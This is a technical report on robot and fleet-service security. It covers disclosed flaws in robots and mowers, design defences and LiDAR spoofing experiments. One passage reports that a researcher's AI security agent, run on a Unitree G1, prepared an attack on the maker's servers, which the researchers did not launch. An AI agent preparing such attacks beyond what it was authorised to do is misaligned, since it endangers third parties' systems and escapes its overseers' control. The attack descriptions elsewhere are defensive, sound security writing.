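INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the web administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop (CVE-2026-12989). Someone with a modified version of the app could join the operator's session without the operator noticing (CVE-2026-12990). Because the messages were not protected against forgery, an attacker on the network could also get between the operator and the robot, disconnect the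 operator and keep them from regaining control (CVE-2026-12991). INCIBE knew of no fix when it published the advisory in July 2026. Its 2025 advisory of the same title, published nine months earlier, listed one critical and two high-severity flaws in an older version.

A Wi-Fi password is a poor substitute for a login because a whole team may share it and rarely change it. The robot should ask each operator to log in and should check each command against that operator's rights. These checks have to run on the robot because an attacker can alter the app. Ecovacs, for example, made the mistake of relying on its app to check the camera PIN. An encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates prevents the third attack. The robot should also accept movement commands from only one operator at a time and show that operator who else is connected.

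Anyone near a dangerous robot should be able to stop it in an emergency, but a network stop command that requires no login lets an attacker freeze the robot wherever they like. A reasonable compromise is to provide a physical stop button that anyone can press and require a login for the network command.

The CVSS 9.8 flaw in robot arms from the Danish maker Universal Robots belongs to the same class as UniPwn's third fault. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) explains that the Dashboard Server, a network service, passed text to the controller's operating system without removing parts that the system would treat as commands. The attack works only if the service is on and the attacker can reach its port. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, and version 5.25.1 fixes it. Customers who can't update yet can turn the service off or limit access to named computers. Universal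 Robots points out that a company firewall typically blocks direct access from the internet, but limiting access to named computers is still important because the firewall won't stop an infected laptop on the factory network.

The table compares the flaws. The Unitree and Ghost Robotics figures come from INCIBE's records, including *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The scores use CVSS version 4, except for UniPwn, which has only a version 3 score.

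| Flaw | Affected versions | Attacker's position | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, CVE-2025-35027 | G1 and H1 up to 1.4.4; Go2 and B2 up to 1.1.8 | Bluetooth range | 7.3 | Unitree announced in September 2025 that it had finished most fixes |
| UniBLEed, CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range | 7.7 | Ownership check in the cloud; firmware 1.5.5.0 reported, not verified |
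| UniBLEed, CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Local network | 8.7 | Firmware 1.5.5.0 reported, not verified |
| Vision 60, CVE-2026-12989 to 12991 | App version 5.5.0 | Robot's Wi-Fi or local network | 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 | None reported in July 2026 |
| Universal Robots, CVE-2026-8153 | PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1 | Any network that reaches the port | 9.3 | Version 5.25.1 |

### Messages between the robot's programs

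The local-network route in UniBLEed shows that outsiders can sometimes send messages through a robot's middleware, although developers often assume that only the robot's own programs can. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists three weaknesses: a bridge that forwarded outside messages into DDS without requiring a login, a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, and a path traversal flaw in the chat service's upload feature. The path traversal flaw let an attacker use a file name to direct a file into a folder where it didn't belong. Another program ran the contents of one such folder with root access, so an attacker who placed a file there could control the whole computer.

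Several changes would each have made the attack harder. The bridge could have required a login and forwarded only a short list of message types. The chat service could have generated its own file names. The program that ran the scripts could have run them without root access, or Unitree could have removed that program from the robots it sells.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's DDS traffic was unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could eavesdrop on topics that carry sound, video and LiDAR data.

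SROS2, a set of tools for switching on and managing the DDS security extension in ROS 2, addresses both problems. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer creates a certificate authority for the robot, which issues each program a certificate and a private key.
2. A signed permissions file lists the topics that each program may publish or read.
3. A second signed file sets the protection for each topic. The choices are no protection, a code that reveals forgery, or full encryption.
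4. When two programs first connect, they check each other's certificates and agree on temporary keys. From then on, the receiver discards any message that fails the check.

In the delivery robot, only the planner would have permission to publish speeds. If an attacker took over the chat program without gaining root access, the motor controller would ignore any speed messages the chat program sent. A buyer should ask whether the maker has set SROS2 to "enforce", because in the permissive setting a program without keys starts without protection.

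The processing cost depends mainly on the size of the messages. The G1's camera produces images of 1920 × 1080 pixels 15 times a second. At 3 bytes per pixel, uncompressed video comes to

1920 × 1080 × 3 bytes × 15 per second ≈ 93 million bytes per second

Assuming one processor core can encrypt a billion bytes per second, the camera program uses about 9% of a core for encryption, and every program that reads the video uses about as much for decryption. Robots often avoid copying large images by letting programs share memory, and encryption usually prevents this. A speed command might be only 50 bytes long, so protecting even 100 commands a second takes almost no processing time. If the robot lacks the computing power to encrypt everything, its maker should at least protect the commands against forgery.

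The bigger obstacle is probably the labour of setting up and maintaining SROS2. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 services and more than 40 data streams on the G1, which gives at least 880 combinations of program and topic to allow or deny. Most should be denied, and a tool can draft the list by recording normal traffic, but someone has to review the draft and revise it when a program changes. A wrong entry often makes a program stop receiving data for no obvious reason. Certificates also expire and have to be replaced. ROS 2 works without SROS2, and most teams begin on a laboratory network that they trust, so they tend to postpone setting it up and then sell the robot without it.

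SROS2 also has limits. An attacker with root access can read a program's private key and impersonate that program. A bridge like the one on the G1 would have a valid certificate of its own, so SROS2 would let its messages through unless the permissions file restricted it to harmless topics. SROS2 also doesn't fix flaws in the middleware itself, and Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 ran Foxy, a version of ROS 2 whose support ended in May 2023.

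### Physical ports and secure boot

Factories test circuit boards through debug ports, which can give direct access to a computer's memory and storage. Makers often leave these ports working in the finished product. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report exposed debug connectors and an accessible serial port inside the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A repair technician, previous owner or short-term renter could use such ports to copy the firmware and any keys in it. A screwed-down lid only delays an attacker, but the maker can disable the ports permanently by burning fuses in the chip, or require a signed unlock code for each repair.

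Someone with access to the storage may also try to replace the software. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by making each stage of start-up check the next:

1. The processor begins with a small program that is permanently part of the chip. In the factory, the robot's maker has also burned a fingerprint of its public key into the chip's fuses.
2. The built-in program loads the first part of the boot code. It compares the maker's public key with the fingerprint and uses the key to check the signature on the code. If either check fails, the robot doesn't start.
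3. The first part of the boot code checks the second part in the same way, and the second part checks the core of the operating system.
4. The operating system checks the robot's programs against a signed list of fingerprints as it reads them from storage.

If one start-up check is missing, an attacker can replace everything that loads after it. For example, the critical start-up flaw on Mayoral-Vilches's list is in U-Boot, a widely used boot program. An attacker who alters the robot's storage can use the flaw to run untrusted code before the checks begin. It affects only robots built with a vulnerable version of U-Boot.

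Secure boot could have blocked the planted start-up program that Makris warned about, because the robot would refuse the altered start-up files at the next restart. It would not have prevented UniPwn itself, which takes over genuine software while it is running. Secure boot only works against planted start-up programs if the signed list includes the start-up scripts as well as the main programs. It also stops owners from changing the protected software. Research customers often buy a robot to program it, so the maker needs to give them a separate area for their own programs, without rights over the boot code or the motor limits.

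### Signed updates

Updates repair flaws, but an attacker who can forge one can replace the robot's software. Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but in February 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reported that an attacker could obtain the key material protecting them and alter an update so that the robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's models at the time. NVD knew of no published way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge, so the more likely danger was that an owner would willingly install a tampered file or that someone would alter a robot before reselling it.

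Encryption hides the contents of an update, but the robot needs the key to read it. In symmetric encryption, the common kind, the same key can also encrypt a new file, so someone who extracts it from the robot could forge an update. With a digital signature, the maker signs the update with a private key that never leaves its protected equipment, and the robot checks the signature with a public key. Someone who takes the robot apart finds only the public key, which can't produce signatures.

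A signature alone still leaves an attacker one option, which is to install an old update. Firmware from before the UniPwn fix, for example, would carry a perfectly genuine signature. The robot therefore needs a rule with two conditions. It installs an update only if

the signature is valid for (firmware + robot model + version number), and version number ≥ minimum version

The signature has to cover the model and version number, or an attacker could change them. The robot stores the minimum version number it will accept in a protected counter that can only go up. After a security fix, the maker raises the minimum so that the robot rejects the vulnerable versions.

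Once the counter has gone up, the owner can't return to the old version, even if the new one makes the robot fall over. Makers commonly deal with this by keeping two copies of the software. The robot installs the update over the second copy, restarts from it, runs its self-tests and raises the counter only if they pass. If they fail, it goes back to the first copy. A robot should do all this while parked with its motors off.

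### What the G1 sends to outside servers

A robot's local software also determines what data leaves the building. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches captured ten minutes of the G1's traffic with a probe that read the data just before the robot encrypted it.

The captured status reports contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, the position of each joint, and a list of running programs with their processor and memory use. The robot was set to send one report every 300 seconds. It connected to two outside servers within about five seconds of starting up, and Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the user and no way to opt out.

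His report also calls the G1 a surveillance platform for sound and video, but on much weaker evidence. The robot has microphones, cameras and software that can stream video to the cloud, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that it sent any sound, images or maps.

The amount of data also argues against video during the capture. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes:

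187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

This is about 400 times less than the 1.03 million bits per second that Mayoral-Vilches gives as the transmission rate, though that figure may have been a momentary connection speed. A rate of 2,500 bits per second is too slow for usable video. But two or three status reports of 4.6 kilobytes each would account for only 9 to 14 kilobytes, so either the robot reported more often than its settings suggest or most of the traffic was something else. Ten minutes of data from one robot isn't enough to determine what a G1 sends over a month, or what it sends when someone requests its camera.

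Unitree disputes the wider claim. According to Pandaily, a technology news outlet, the company says its robots work offline by default, connect to the internet only if the user authorises it, and then send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. Joint positions might count as health status. Unitree also says the servers are in Singapore or the customer's own region, whereas Mayoral-Vilches places them in China. A longer, independent capture of network traffic, starting with a new, unused robot, could resolve most of this disagreement.

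Mayoral-Vilches broke only one of the two layers of encryption that protect the G1's configuration files. He recovered the key to the outer layer in under 0.02 seconds and found that all G1s share it. The inner layer depends on each robot's hardware, and he could not break it after more than 500 attempts. He also praises the robot for creating new passwords each time it starts. He gives the design a B+ and, in comparing it with the industry, credits the G1 with having no secrets written into its software. That claim is hard to reconcile with the shared key he recovered.

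He also ran his company's AI security agent on the robot itself. It found a private key for the cloud connection in a file that any program could read. It also found a program that did not check the identity of the server it connected to. The agent prepared an attack on Unitree's servers, but the researchers did not carry it out. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only defensive AI of this kind can protect such robots, but the faults he found have ordinary remedies: stricter file permissions, certificate checks and a different key for each robot.

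An owner who doesn't want to send this data can put the robot on a separate network and block its outgoing connections at the firewall. This also cuts off remote control and automatic updates, so someone has to download each new version, check that it comes from the maker and install it by hand.

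## Securing the cloud services that control whole fleets

Most owners leave their robots online because the app, live camera and automatic updates all depend on the maker's fleet service. A Bluetooth attacker has to get within radio range, but someone who can misuse the fleet service may reach thousands of robots from one location. In 2026 researchers found that the fleet services of the Chinese drone maker DJI, the American appliance maker SharkNinja and Yarbo all accepted working credentials for robots that those credentials should not have covered.

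### How a fleet service passes messages

Many fleet services use MQTT, and the central server that passes on the messages is called a message broker. As in ROS 2, each message goes to a named topic. A mower with the serial number 1042 might have the topics `mowers/1042/status` and `mowers/1042/command`. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The mower opens an encrypted connection to the broker and proves its identity with its credential, often a certificate and a private key.
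2. It subscribes to its command topic and regularly publishes its battery level, position and errors to its status topic.
3. The owner logs in to the app, and the service looks up which robots belong to that account.
4. The owner taps "start mowing". The app publishes the command, and the broker passes it to the mower.
5. Maps and updates are usually too large for this channel, so the mower receives a download link and fetches the file from a storage server.

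Authentication happens in steps 1 and 3. Authorisation has to happen every time someone subscribes to a topic, publishes to one or downloads a file. The service should carry out a request only if

the credential is valid, and the robot is within the credential's scope, and the credential permits this action

The broker has to check the second and third conditions because a standard MQTT message does not identify its sender. When the mower receives "start mowing", nothing in the message shows whether its owner or a stranger published it.

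MQTT also has wildcards, which let a subscriber request the same topic for every serial number at once. A maker's monitoring system needs them, but customers don't. If the broker lets a customer use one, that customer receives every robot's status, often including the serial numbers needed to send those robots commands.

Sensible permissions for the mower might look like this:

| Who is connecting | May receive | May publish |
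|---|---|---|
| Mower 1042 | Its own commands | Its own status |
| The owner of mower 1042 | Status of mower 1042 | A fixed list of commands to mower 1042 |
| A support technician | Status of mower 1042, while the owner's approval lasts | Diagnostic commands to mower 1042, for the same period |
| The maker's monitoring system | Status of all mowers | Nothing |

### DJI Romo, Shark and Yarbo

Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. When the app contacted DJI's servers, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that DJI's service accepted the token for his own vacuum as valid for the others, which were in more than 20 countries. He could see live camera images and floor plans and listen through the microphones. Azdoufal's token was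 genuine, so the flaw was in authorisation (checking which vacuums the token covered), although IAPP calls it an authentication flaw.

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found a similar fault in SharkNinja's Shark vacuums. He extracted the certificate from a vacuum he had bought. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that SharkNinja's access policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the service, did not restrict the certificate to that vacuum, so its holder could listen to other Shark vacuums and send them commands. Each certificate works in only one AWS region, a group of data centres in one part of the world, so it could reach only the vacuums connected to that region.

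A program on each vacuum made this worse by running text from the robot's cloud record as a command with root access. An attacker could use this to read the home map and the Wi-Fi password, or to watch through the camera. A vacuum probably needs no more than a dozen remote commands, such as start, pause and return to the dock. If the program had accepted only those, a stranger with the certificate could still have started other people's vacuums but could not have run their own software on them.

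During 24 hours in one region, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) returned a reply indicating that the vacuum supported the remote-command feature, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. He tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought, so the figure is an estimate of how many an attacker could have commanded in that region. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a penetration tester who calls the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". SharkNinja says it has fixed the flaw, which it could do on the server without updating any vacuums.

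Yarbo's service had the widest scope. Its app contained a broker login shared by all users and robots. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) explains that anyone could extract this login from the app, read the status of the worldwide fleet and command any robot by its serial number. CISA lists the missing authorisation as a separate flaw, because a customer's personal login would have had the same reach. Yarbo therefore needed to add authorisation, which also required removing the shared login, because a broker can't tie a login that everyone shares to one owner's robot. CISA knew of no malicious use of either flaw when it published the advisory in June.

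| | DJI Romo | Shark | Yarbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Token for the researcher's own vacuum | Certificate from a vacuum the researcher bought | Login built into the app; separately, a shared root password |
| Credential scope | Roughly 7,000 vacuums in more than 20 countries | Vacuums in one AWS region, where 673,816 gave the relevant reply | The worldwide fleet |
| What the researcher did | Received data from other people's vacuums | Ran commands on his own vacuums | Steered other people's mowers, one of them onto a journalist |
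| Where the repair belongs | Fleet service | Fleet service, and the command program on the vacuum | App, fleet service and firmware |

### What the Yarbo test showed

The fullest account of the Yarbo demonstration is *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026), written by the journalist who took part. Hollister describes lying on the ground at the home of a Yarbo owner in the United States, with the owner's permission, while Andreas Makris controlled the mower from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. Makris kept the blades off and drove the mower in reverse so that its treads would reach Hollister first. It climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned him down until Makris backed it off. The mower therefore touched a person, although the summary in the OECD's incident monitor describes a near miss.

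The test is strong evidence that an attacker could drive the mower from another continent, and that nothing on the machine prevented it from running onto a person. Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) also concludes that the mower has no hardwired protection against obstacles. The test can't establish that, because the mower was reversing and some machines detect obstacles only in front.

The mower's owner, a retired network architect, had put it on an isolated guest network. This made the leaked Wi-Fi password much less useful for reaching his other devices, but Makris could still drive the mower because the commands came through a connection the mower had opened.

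Published counts of the robots differ by almost a factor of two. Hollister reports that Makris was tracking over 11,000 worldwide and had a map showing about 5,400 in the United States and Europe. Kaspersky writes that Makris was tracking 6,000 when he published his study, and the radio station WFMD also reports that roughly 6,000 were affected. Hollister's article and the study appeared on the same day, 7 May 2026, so growth in sales can't explain the gap. The smaller figure may cover mainly the United States and Europe, or it may count only robots that were online at one time, but neither explanation is confirmed. The larger figure is safer for estimating damage because the shared credentials also covered offline robots.

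It is less clear whether an attacker can restart a Yarbo after someone has pressed its emergency-stop button. Makris says a remote command can release the stop. Hollister and Kaspersky both report this as his claim, and Hollister's account of the test does not mention anyone pressing the button. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) states it as fact, but adds little support because it also wrongly says the mower ran over Makris, who was in Germany.

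Yarbo's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted in a statement that Makris's core technical findings were accurate, but did not mention the emergency stop (Yarbo, 2026). Makris's claim about the stop is plausible, because someone with root access can often override a stop that depends on software, but he has not published a demonstration. An owner who presses the emergency stop on a misbehaving mower should also switch off its power before going near the blades.

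### Per-robot permissions and short-lived credentials

The first defence is to make the broker deny everything that a rule does not explicitly allow, and to write separate rules for each robot. Yarbo says it has done this, so users and robots can exchange messages only with robots they own or have permission to use.

A maker can test its rules with two robots registered to different accounts. The tester uses the first account to try to read the second robot's status, send it a command and download its map, then repeats the attempts with the first robot's credential. All six attempts should fail. The maker should run this test automatically before every change to the service. The test would probably have caught all three of the 2026 flaws. A buyer can reasonably ask to see the results.

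Any broker inside the robot needs the same rules. AHA!'s *Open MQTT orchestration without read/write ACLs in Yarbo robot firmware* (2026) describes a second broker, on the robot itself, that let anyone on the same network read data and send control messages without logging in. AHA! is a group of security researchers that helped Makris publish his findings.

The second defence is to make credentials expire soon. The robot keeps a long-lived certificate, ideally in a protected chip, and uses it only to obtain a temporary credential for the broker. Yarbo reports that its robots now work this way. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment, it remains valid on average for half its lifetime:

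- a credential that lasts five years works for another two and a half years;
- one that lasts 24 hours works for another 12 hours.

Short credential lifetimes don't help much if the thief has also copied the robot's certificate, because the thief can then keep requesting new credentials until the maker blocks that robot. Short lifetimes also make the robots dependent on the server that issues the credentials. If credentials last only ten minutes, even a brief outage could disconnect the whole fleet, so a lifetime of a day may be better for a lawn mower.

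How a maker creates the credentials also matters. According to Kohlmann's statement, Yarbo will derive each robot's password from its identity. This is safe only if the calculation also uses a secret that never leaves the server. An attacker could easily use the serial number to derive the key for the Wi-Fi link between Ecovacs vacuums and their base stations, according to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*.

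### Maintenance access that the owner approves

Remote access is useful to makers because technicians can repair many faults without a visit. A home router normally blocks incoming connections, so the robot opens a connection to the maker's server, called a tunnel, which the technician uses to reach the robot.

Yarbo's tunnel gave root access to every robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) reports that owners had no setting to turn the tunnel off and that it survived a factory reset. AHA!'s *Hardcoded credentials in Yarbo robot firmware* (2026) confirms that all the robots had the same root password. Hollister adds that if an owner changed this password, firmware updates restored it.

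AHA! estimated a CVSS score of 7.2 for the tunnel, which is high but not critical, partly because an attacker needs an administrator's password to use it. But an attacker could learn that password from the firmware of any one robot. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so an analyst who reads only the tunnel's score would underestimate the risk.

Yarbo first planned to keep the tunnel for authorised staff and then changed its mind. Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, reports that owners will now choose whether to install the tunnel, which will work only once. A careful version of this could work as follows:

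1. The owner requests help and approves the session by pressing a button on the robot.
2. The fleet service issues a credential for one technician, one robot and one hour.
3. The robot opens the tunnel and shows a light for as long as it stays open. The wheels and blades remain locked unless the owner is present and separately allows movement.
4. The service records each command, and the owner can read the record and end the session at any time.
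5. The robot closes the tunnel after an hour and deletes the credential.

The robot itself has to check that its owner has approved opening the tunnel. Kohlmann told Hollister that a set-up script for the tunnel would probably remain on each machine until the user triggers it. If a message from the cloud could also trigger the script, someone who had broken into the fleet service could reopen the tunnel without the owner's approval.

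Yarbo is giving each robot its own root password and will not share it with owners. This is sensible, but it also makes it harder for owners to check that the tunnel has gone. Kohlmann said Makris might be able to validate the changes. In a later update, Yarbo (2026) said it had revoked the old tunnel credentials and disabled the server connections behind them.

### Logs, rate limits and a second approval

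A log should record who did what to which robot, when and why. Yarbo plans to log the technician, reason, work order and time for each maintenance session. The log should be on a separate system, where the people who send commands can't edit it.

Monitoring should cover requests to read data as well as commands, because reading alone can do harm. Makris could see owners' email addresses and the exact positions of their homes, and he found 12 Yarbo robots within 3 kilometres of a major power plant. Unusual read requests are also easy to detect. A household rarely has more than two or three robots, so the service could raise an alarm when one credential accesses more than five. The Shark certificate, which received traffic from 1.5 million vacuums in a day, would have set off such an alarm almost immediately.

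Rate limits give the maker time to respond to an alarm. If one credential can command at most a fixed number of different robots per minute, then

robots reached ≤ limit per minute × minutes until the maker blocks the credential

Suppose each support account is limited to commanding 20 robots a minute, and the security team takes 30 minutes to block a stolen account. An attacker using that account could reach 600 robots before being blocked, and would need more than nine hours to reach 11,000. The service also needs a limit across all accounts, because an attacker with 50 stolen accounts could otherwise work 50 times as fast.

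Some actions, such as an update or a change to a safety setting, do have to reach the whole fleet. The service should require two employees to approve these actions, each using their own account and device. The second employee needs to see the exact file and the list of robots, or the approval becomes a formality. Halting an update should need only one person, because an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than a late one.

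These checks do not help if the attacker controls the fleet service itself and can switch them off. A maker can guard against this by having both employees sign each fleet-wide command with keys stored outside the service. The robots then check both signatures before carrying out the command.

### Releasing updates in stages

Signature checks can't catch malicious code that an attacker adds to an update before the maker signs it. Releasing each update in stages limits how many robots receive the code. For example, in a fleet of 11,000, the maker sends the update to 110 robots (1%), watches for problems, expands to 1,100 (10%), watches again, and only then sends it to the rest.

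The benefit depends on whether anyone notices the problem in time. Assume that every robot in a stage installs the update at once, that a single report makes the maker halt the release, and that reports from different robots are independent. If each affected robot has a 2% chance of producing a report during a stage, the chance of halting the release at 110 robots is

1 − 0.98¹¹⁰ ≈ 89%

| Chance of a report from each affected robot, per stage | Halted at 110 robots | Halted at 1,100 | Reaches all 11,000 | Average number reached |
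|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 11% | Almost never | About 220 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 60% | 30% | About 3,900 |
| 0% (the update stays dormant during both stages) | Never | Never | Always | 11,000 |

Releasing updates in stages works well when a bad update causes visible trouble, but poorly when an attacker delays the damage. To catch a less obvious attack, the maker should compare the updated robots with the others and look for new outgoing connections, unexpected programs or changes in motor current. It should also choose the first 1% of robots at random from all models, because a fault may affect only one model. An attacker who controls the release account could try to skip the stages, so moving to the next stage should also require a second approval.

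When an update repairs a flaw that is already public, robots that have to wait for it stay vulnerable. Yarbo sent its new root passwords to 1,000 of its 11,000 robots first, about 9%, and to the others in later waves. A first stage larger than 1% seems reasonable when attackers can already read about the flaw.

### Fleet managers in warehouses and factories

A warehouse fleet manager assigns jobs to vehicles and keeps two of them from entering the same crossing at the same time. Often it also opens doors and calls lifts. The technology is similar to a home-robot service's. VDA 5050, a German standard that lets one fleet manager control vehicles from several makers, also uses MQTT and leaves security to whoever configures the broker.

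A fleet manager has to command every vehicle on the site, so its credential can't be limited to one robot. Protection has to come from strict control over who can log in to the fleet manager and from limits the fleet manager cannot change, such as a maximum speed set in each vehicle's safety-rated controller.

In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the server that manages Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and linen around hospitals. One flaw (CVE-2022-1070) let someone without a login connect to the server and take control of the robots. Another (CVE-2022-1066) let an outsider create an administrator account. Hospitals run the server on their own premises, so an attacker normally had to get into the hospital's network first, but Cynerio found some servers that were reachable from the internet. Aethon released a version that fixed the flaws.

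Hosting the fleet manager on site reduces the number of robots exposed to one break-in but makes security fixes slower to reach them all. Suppose a maker has 300 customers with 40 robots each. With a shared cloud service, one missing authorisation check could expose all 12,000 robots, but one patch would protect them all. With on-site servers, an attacker who breaks into one site reaches only 40 robots, but each customer has to install the patch. If 80% of them do so within three months, 60 sites with 2,400 robots are still vulnerable.

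On-site hosting loses much of its advantage if the maker's technicians use the same maintenance password at every site, because an attacker who steals it could again reach all 12,000 vehicles. Each site should therefore have its own maintenance account, which stays disabled until someone at the site enables it for a particular repair.

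## Checking what sensors, cameras and microphones report

Strict permissions and signed updates keep outsiders out of a robot's software, but they don't stop sensor spoofing, adversarial inputs or prompt injection. The equipment for these attacks ranges from a custom-built laser system to a sheet of paper. On the points scale used for the mower, an attack that needs the laser system would rate as noticeably less feasible, while needing only a sheet of paper would add no points.

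### False signals to LiDAR and other sensors

A LiDAR may record a false distance if another laser of the same wavelength hits it. In an injection attack, well-timed pulses make the LiDAR detect an object that isn't there, and the robot brakes. In a removal attack, a large number of pulses mask the true reflections, and the LiDAR no longer detects a person. Removal is usually more dangerous because the robot keeps moving.

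Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), tried both on a private road. Their roadside device found the LiDAR on a car's roof with an infrared camera and used a motor to keep its lasers pointed at it. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. The table gives the removal results at 60 km/h for two LiDARs, from four runs each.

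| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: detection without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, so the attack on the Livox sensor lasted long enough to cause a collision. The Hesai figures are harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. If "success" means that the software missed the pedestrian, the attack did not make misses more frequent at that distance.

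Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, a free driving program. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without an attack, but drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h under the removal attack. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and remained stopped until the attack ended.

These tests, run at about the speed of a delivery robot, are good evidence that false LiDAR data can affect how a vehicle drives. They are weaker evidence that the attack would work on a busy street. The team ran the vehicle tests only at night, for safety, and used an older LiDAR with a predictable scan. The road was flat and straight, and the team had to know the LiDAR's height in advance because the device could aim only from side to side. A knee-high robot bobs up and down on uneven paving, and pedestrians walk through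 the beam. But an attacker can get much closer to a slow robot than to a car. Earlier researchers had attacked a vehicle moving at 5 km/h from up to 10 metres away.

Many robots also work out their position by matching LiDAR scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on this process, using a device that can follow a moving target outdoors at up to 50 metres. On a real ground vehicle, injecting false points into the scans caused position errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres, which could put a delivery robot on the road instead of the pavement. Injecting points had worked better than removing them in simulation, but removal worked better on the real vehicle, so makers should be careful about using simulations to decide which attack to defend against first. *SLAMSpoof* presents the test as the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot during a long journey.

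Satellite positioning, which many robotic mowers use, has a similar weakness because the signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with stronger false ones. A mower that calculates its position as 10 metres too far west may leave the garden without detecting that it has crossed the boundary.

An ultrasonic sensor detects the echo of its own sound pulse, so another sound source can create a false early echo or hide the real one. Motion sensors often contain tiny vibrating parts, and loud sound at a matching pitch can disturb them and produce a false reading of rotation. A four-legged robot uses these readings to keep its balance, so a false one could make it fall.

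### Comparing two sensors

A robot with two kinds of distance sensor can check one against the other. Suppose the delivery robot's LiDAR reports an obstacle at 2.0 m, with a standard error of 0.05 m, and its depth camera reports 2.6 m, with a standard error of 0.15 m. (The standard error is the typical size of a sensor's random error.) If the two errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a combined standard error of

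√(0.05² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.158 m

The gap of 0.6 m is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.158 ≈ 3.8 combined standard errors. With a limit of three, the robot flags it.

Sensors that nobody is attacking will also exceed the limit occasionally. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens in 0.27% of readings. At 10 readings a second, the robot takes 36,000 readings an hour, which gives

36,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 97 false alarms an hour

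A robot that stopped 97 times an hour would be useless, so the maker can require three flagged readings in a row:

36,000 × 0.0027³ ≈ 0.0007 false alarms an hour

This is about one false alarm every 1,400 hours. The drawback is a delay of up to 0.3 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels up to 30 cm.

The second calculation also assumes that each reading's error is independent of the one before, which is often untrue. A depth camera that faces a low sun or a glass door may be wrong for several seconds, and the robot could then raise false alarms much more often than once in 1,400 hours. The maker should record how often the sensors disagree during a few weeks of normal use and set the limit from that.

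An attacker who knows the limit can keep a false shift below it. A shift of 0.4 m, for example, is only 2.5 combined standard errors. Random error will still push about a third of the readings over the limit, but the robot raises an alarm only after three such readings in a row. The attacker has about a 64% chance of maintaining the shift for two seconds without an alarm, long enough for the robot to reach an obstacle 2 m away. To allow for this, the robot can keep an extra 0.5 m from obstacles, slightly more than the largest average gap that the limit permits (3 × 0.158 ≈ 0.47 m).

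Comparing the sensors also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. When they disagree, the robot should use the shorter distance for braking. It should treat a direction with no LiDAR returns as unknown, because a removal attack leaves a gap in the data and there is no distance to compare. Both rules make a collision less likely but make it easier for someone with a laser to stop the robot.

### Why the other checks on signals can fail

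A second type of sensor helps only if the robot's software gives its readings enough weight. Sato and colleagues point out that many self-driving systems rely heavily on LiDAR, so a vehicle could drive on even if its camera detected a pedestrian. Adding another LiDAR may not help much, because LiDARs interfere with each other where their views overlap, so usually only one covers each direction. Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors have published weaknesses too, but deceiving two types of sensor consistently and at the same moment is considerably harder than deceiving one.

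Signal authentication lets a sensor check whether a signal is genuine. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or send them in pairs with a particular interval, and ignore reflections that don't match. Random timing defeats the injection attack that Sato and colleagues used. Paired pulses gave less protection against removal:

- On the Livox Mid-360, the pattern was so simple that the basic removal attack got past it.
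- On two Hesai models, a more advanced attack removed at least 96% of the points within an angle of 20 degrees. When the attackers widened the angle to 60 degrees, the share on one of these models, the XT32, fell to 38%.

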